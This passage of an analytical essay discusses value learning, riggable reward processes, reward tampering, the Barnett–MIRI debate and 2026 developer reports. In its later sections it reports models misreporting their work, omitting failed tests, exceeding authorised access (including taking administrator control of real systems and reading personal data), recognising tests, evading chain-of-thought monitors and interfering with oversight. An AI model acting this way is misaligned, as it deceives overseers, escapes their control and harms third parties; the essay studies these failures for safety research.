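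The researchers tested this in a small grid where an agent could become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the agent could ask its mother or its father which career was right. The counterfactual agent aimed for the career its mother would have named if it had gone directly to her, and the researchers scored both agents by that standard.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
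|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to its mother for an answer it could already predict, because banking would count fully only after it heard her answer. In the second, it avoided both parents, stayed undecided and went for the banker's money. In the third, it asked its father because he was closer.

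The experiment illustrates the definitions but leaves out the hardest part, because the researchers chose the mother's answer as the standard. In a real system, someone would have to define "mother" and "asking" precisely enough for a machine to predict an answer that nobody gave.

Armstrong and colleagues also warned that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with corrigibility. If designers lock the process in advance, the machine can't steer it, but they can't repair it when they discover a mistake. If they leave it open to repair, the machine may influence the people who make the repairs. Armstrong and colleagues suggested looking for a compromise, a process that is almost unriggable and easier to modify.

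### Reward tampering and trained models

For agents that can change their own rewards, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, added up over time, can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment that has both a shutdown action and a tampering action. After shutdown, every reward is 0. Tampering permanently replaces all rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. The paper proposes keeping separate rewards for safety and for the task, and consulting the task reward only after the agent has satisfied the safety ones.

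The proof assumes that the agent values whatever reward it will receive after tampering. A value learner that follows Dewey's rule treats rewards only as evidence, so the result is a stronger warning about reinforcement learners than about value learning in general.

None of these theorems directly describes today's large language models. The off-switch game assumes an agent that assigns explicit probabilities to what a person wants and chooses the action with the highest expected value. A language model trained on human feedback may not work this way, so testing whether it accepts shutdown neither confirms nor refutes CHAI's theorem. If the model resists, that is important evidence about its training, and if it accepts, it may only have learned to follow instructions.

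The results on rigging require fewer assumptions. They apply when a system's actions affect the feedback that will later define its reward, and the system gains from changing that feedback. Human-feedback training that keeps collecting new comparisons meets the first condition, because people judge what the model has produced. It does not necessarily meet the second if each round of training rewards the model only for its score from the current reward model. An assistant that learned from one user's reactions for months, and was rewarded for total approval over that time, could meet both. It might then gain by encouraging the user to want things that are easy to provide.

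## Whether an AI that understands human values will act on them

FHI, MIRI and CHAI developed most of their theories of value learning before language models could discuss ethics. A current model can usually explain why a machine told to cure cancer shouldn't kidnap test subjects, and why a robot should ask before it throws out someone's papers. It learned this from human writing and from people's comparisons of its answers, without anyone writing a rule for either case.

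Whether this solves the value-learning problem depends on the answers to three questions:

- Can a model predict what people would judge to be good?
- Would those predictions be a safe goal for a powerful system that searches for whatever scores highest?
- Does the model act on what it knows, even when that makes its task harder or nobody seems to be checking?

A model could do well on one of these and badly on the others. A con artist, for example, can predict people's judgments very well and use that knowledge against them.

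### Barnett's argument

In 2023, GPT-4's abilities started a dispute about whether MIRI's researchers had been wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that the researchers should now expect it to be easier to make AI systems do what people want.

Barnett distinguished between understanding values, specifying them and caring about them. A system that understands values has an accurate internal picture of them, but it might lie about them or say nothing. To specify values, people need a function they can consult that judges a described outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. A system cares about values if it tries to bring about outcomes that fit them.

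Barnett's claim was about specifying human values. GPT-4 gave sensible answers when people asked it whether an outcome was good, so he thought it was well on the way to being the function that MIRI had expected to be hard to build. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

Barnett took his evidence about MIRI's expectations from MIRI's own examples. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. GPT-4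 generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said, and Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail badly at tasks like filling a cauldron.

Barnett also considered the objection that a superintelligence would need better moral judgment than an ordinary person's. He replied that MIRI had not set such a high standard in its own essays. Yudkowsky's story is about capturing the judgments that the wisher would make. Yudkowsky had also written that by calling alignment difficult, he meant that it was hard to build a system that would not kill nearly everyone, not that it was hard to give one perfect values.

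### What the older texts support

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. His point about wishes was that human values contain a lot of detail, and designers have to get all of it into the system's goals. He thought even a simple goal would be hard to put there reliably, and a complicated one harder. He thought getting the same detail into the system's predictions helps only a little, and compared it to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

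MIRI's 2015 report on value learning gives some support to both sides. Soares wrote that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily follow them, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is wrong. He also thought that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the information its designers needed, and that the hard part would be making it use that information correctly. MIRI's researchers said much the same in 2023.

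But the same report says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person is "no easy task". It also lists two open specification problems: finding what the labels in the training data refer to, and noticing what the examples leave open. Yudkowsky had been more explicit in 2008, when he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant conveying the boundaries of a category such as "good", which he thought no set of training examples could fully mark out.

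Barnett is therefore right that MIRI treated specification as a serious problem of its own, though MIRI says, correctly, that it never thought solving that problem would be enough. The more important disagreement is about timing. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had argued that programmers would have to write a system's goals before it was intelligent enough to understand human values, and that once it understood them, it would have no reason to replace those goals.

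Language models came to understand a good deal about human values early, while developers could still retrain them. This favours the optimists, because developers can now use that understanding in training. Barnett quotes an admission from MIRI's side that its researchers had not expected AI to become so good at language so soon.

Barnett argued that a designer no longer has to describe human values in detail, because a very short program can query a language model about what is good. A critic answered that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. That is a real advantage, but the system still has to act on the answer.

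### Predicting what people would say

Barnett based his claim about GPT-4 on how it behaved in conversation, not on an experiment. Researchers have since come to use language models in place of human judges in their own work. Smart and colleagues found many examples when they reviewed papers on value alignment, and they had to add a question to their review about whether the researchers had consulted any people about their values.

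This shows that researchers find models' judgments useful, but not that the judgments are accurate. If researchers train one model on another's judgments without comparing those judgments with people's, both models may make the same mistakes.

The dispute also comes partly from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked. MIRI often meant what people would want after much more thought, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Training on human writing gives a model a great deal of evidence about what people say they value, but much less about conclusions that nobody has reached yet.

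In the 2023 discussion, Soares thought it was easy to work out what to do if someone is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but hard to find concepts that a very powerful system could safely pursue as far as possible. He doubted that even a perfect record of people's answers to moral dilemmas would contain those concepts, because a good future also depends on how people would develop their ideas.

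When Barnett asked for a specific prediction, Soares suggested a test in which a model trained only on text from before 1990, and so on none of the later work on the subject, is asked what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind. A model could fail it and still judge ordinary outcomes very well, and most people would fail it too.

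The optimists have the stronger case on everyday questions. Language models have made it much less plausible that machines will learn what people ordinarily want only when it is too late to use that knowledge. It is still unclear whether a model could work out what people would want on reflection, partly because there is no agreed answer to compare with the model's.

### Using the predictions as a goal

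A system that searches widely for plans that a judge rates highly can be dangerous even if the judge is nearly always right. Suppose the system considers a million plans, of which 100 are excellent. The judge rates all 100 as excellent, but also gives that rating to one in every thousand of the others. It is correct on 99.9% of the plans, yet about 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 it rates as excellent are not. If the system picks one of those 1,100 at random, it has a 91% chance of picking a plan that was wrongly rated.

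A weaker system with the same judge is much safer. If it considers only ten ordinary plans, the chance that the judge wrongly rates any of them excellent is about 1%. Tests on a few ordinary plans would therefore make the judge look reliable, whichever system used it.

A second judge could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Only about one of the 1,000 bad plans would then get past both, leaving 101 plans, of which 100 would be excellent. But if the second judge were a copy of the first, all 1,000 bad plans would get through.

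Training against reward models produces a similar failure: a language model finds answers that score well but that people dislike. The results on over-optimisation therefore favour the pessimists on this point, but they do not show that every use of a model's judgments is unsafe. Developers can limit how hard a system searches, get new judgments from people as its behaviour changes, or have it ask for help with unfamiliar plans.

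Soares described a case where asking people would not help. Suppose a system looks for moral arguments that its operators would approve of after hearing them. Among thoughtful people, persuasive arguments are often sound, but a very powerful search might find one that is persuasive because it causes a psychotic breakdown or a religious conversion. If the system shows someone the argument and asks whether it is valid, the argument may already have affected that person's answer.

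Barnett's human-level standard does not address this problem. Ordinary people can judge most arguments they hear because few come from a superhuman search for whatever will persuade them. Human judgment may be good enough for daily life and still fail against arguments found by such a search.

### Why training might not make a system care

A defender of MIRI's position in the 2023 discussion gave a general reason to expect a system's knowledge to improve faster than its values. A system that misunderstands chemistry will make failed predictions, and the same faults in its reasoning will probably cause errors in other subjects. But a system that doesn't care about people can predict chemistry just as well as one that does.

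Another participant objected that developers decide what training penalises. If half of a model's training examples reward good conduct, training will penalise bad conduct as much as false beliefs. The feedback can also become more detailed as the model improves. A model that has learned never to lie can then learn exceptions, such as lying to protect someone from a murderer.

MIRI's defender replied with an example in which programmers train a system to make diamonds. Suppose the system wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to get the chance. During training, it makes just as many diamonds as a system that wants them for their own sake. Training rewards both equally, so it doesn't move the first system towards the goal its programmers intended.

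A better understanding of human values doesn't necessarily make a system more likely to end up with them, because a better understanding of the world makes other goals easier to specify too. Suppose a model needs 20 bits to specify the goal "what people want" and 15 bits to specify "what people will praise", and both goals fit its training equally well. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the model is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to end up seeking praise. A more knowledgeable model might need only 12 and 7 bits, but the difference is still 5 bits, so praise is still 32 times as likely.

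Optimists can reject the assumptions behind these examples. Training may not favour simple goals, and a model may never develop a hidden long-term goal if nothing in its training rewards one. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting people's preferences and did not have similar preferences of its own, and nobody in the discussion had a reliable way to tell.

Both systems in the diamond example behave well in training, so good behaviour there can't establish whether an AI will act on the human values it understands. More useful evidence comes from situations that training did not cover, especially ones in which a model could get more done by ignoring what people want.

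### Values written in ordinary language

Companies now write down the values they want their models to have. This doesn't contradict the older argument that nobody can write human values by hand, which was about formal goals, where anything the designer leaves out gets no weight. A document in ordinary language can be much shorter because the model already knows roughly what words such as "honest" and "harm" mean. In this respect, developers are doing something close to what Barnett expected.

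*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. The company uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and used human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expected a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts.

OpenAI's equivalent of Claude's constitution is its Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes a revision that organises the document around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. He considers the Spec a set of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution puts more weight on character. OpenAI removed sections that told models to love humanity and be curious,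 describing them as guidance on style, but Mowshowitz disagreed with that description.

The Spec also asks models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. If a model expects that a user would not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with them. In an assistance game, Ana's robot checks with her because it expects more reward from asking. A language model instead has a written instruction to check, and whether it complies depends on how well its training worked.

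One change in the Spec concerns the kind of mistake the broom made. OpenAI moved the control of side effects from the principles that users can't override to those they can. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Opus thought the change would make no practical difference, given what users could already do. But it shows that a written value also needs a rule about who can set it aside. A user who tells an agent to finish a job no matter what may not have thought about the side effects.

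Neither document is evidence that a model has the values the document describes. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligned the models with human values. No independent evaluation had confirmed this claim.

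Developers test how their models behave, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports mixed results. The model rarely refused harmless requests. In single exchanges, it gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly when people asked about illegal drugs. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model compared, but also refused malicious requests least often.

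These results don't separate knowledge from motivation. A model may help a criminal because it believes his story, or it may recognise the harm and help anyway. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the model to judge each request first, then checking whether it carries out the ones it called harmful. Even then, an inconsistent answer might be an ordinary error rather than a sign of a hidden goal.

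### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them.

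Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train a model that persists through obstacles but stays within its permitted limits.

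For example, suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for under £100 and the hotel's website rejects the payment. A lazy agent would give up, but a persistent one might try a second card that the user had saved for work expenses. If training rewards finished bookings and rarely penalises using the wrong card, it will encourage agents to try the second card. This would be a milder version of what happened in the village, where the machine kept increasing the harvest and ignored the drinking water. OpenAI had not established that this was the cause, and said it would investigate.

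These findings only moderately favour the pessimists about conduct. A model that can discuss honesty in detail may still give a false account of its own work. But the tests did not show that GPT-6.1 had a hidden long-term goal, and none of these accounts gives failure rates showing how common the behaviour was. OpenAI also found the problem before release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

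OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. Removing that access makes some kinds of harm less likely, but it doesn't change what a model would do if it had access.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own evaluation of both models. They performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a programming agent knows that one of its tests failed and does not mention it, the user gets a misleading report even though the agent had the right information. Teaching the agent more about programming or honesty may not help if its training still makes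 a successful-looking report more likely to earn a reward.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. Soares warned in 2015 that a system with goals its operators disliked might pass every test, because passing would be its only way out of the testing environment. The more often a model recognises tests, the less researchers can infer from its good results about how it will behave elsewhere, although a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it.

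Researchers have hoped to get around this by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post gave this as an example of how language skills could make AI safer, since people can more easily check a system that has to think in words. In some of OpenAI's tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. People can still compare what a model writes with what it does, but they can't assume the written reasoning is complete.

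### What Anthropic's "low" rating measures

In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. This rating is a judgment about how likely a disaster is, not about whether the model cares about human values. A model with bad values could receive the same rating if it were unable to do much damage or if people would probably stop it.

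Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims and a 1% chance that it could act on them without anyone stopping it. The risk of disaster is then 0.1%. The risk is the same if the chance of dangerous aims is 1% and the chance that it could act on them unstopped is 10%, but only the second case gives much reason for confidence in the model's values.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both kinds of reasoning. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Its case against hidden misalignment draws on the training process, tests of the models, models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, and experience with earlier models.

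Anthropic's conclusion from each of these lines of evidence is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but its combined conclusion is "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the lines of evidence could fail for different reasons. But if several depend on tests that a model can recognise, they could all fail together. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and says that its models may detect tests more often than it believes.

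Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card. It said that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes incidents from Anthropic's October filing with the US financial regulator. Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions indicated that they had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

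Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company first told Congress that the mistake in the setup, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, and that it later retracted that account.

The incidents fit at least two explanations. The models may have cared about avoiding harm but believed the systems were part of an exercise, or they may have pursued the task without caring whether the systems were real. As with Bob's smoking, a false belief combined with one set of values can produce the same behaviour as a true belief combined with another. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem about people, but the same ambiguity arises when people try to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour.

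Unlike with a person, researchers can run a model thousands of times, change one detail and compare the results. If the model stops the behavior as soon as it learns that a system is real, this supports the explanation that it held a false belief. If it continues, that explanation becomes much less plausible. But the experiment may mislead researchers if the model can tell that they are testing how it responds to this information.

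The filing also says that AI models, including Anthropic's, have tried to interfere with their evaluation or oversight, and that models assigned to assess other models have behaved badly themselves. This is stronger evidence for the pessimists than an accidental break-in, because it can make it harder for people to find out what else is wrong. It also weakens the case for using language models to judge other models, even if they know what people would say.

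The "low" rating nonetheless has some outside support. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. In November, Anthropic gave the same rating to its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These assessments count against the view that current models are likely to cause a catastrophe soon, but they offer much less evidence about whether the same training would produce good values in systems that people could no longer contain or supervise.

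In November, OpenAI also opened its models to more outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and sets rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. These assessors could help show whether a model misunderstood its instructions or understood but disregarded them, if they can rerun an incident under different conditions and publish what they find.
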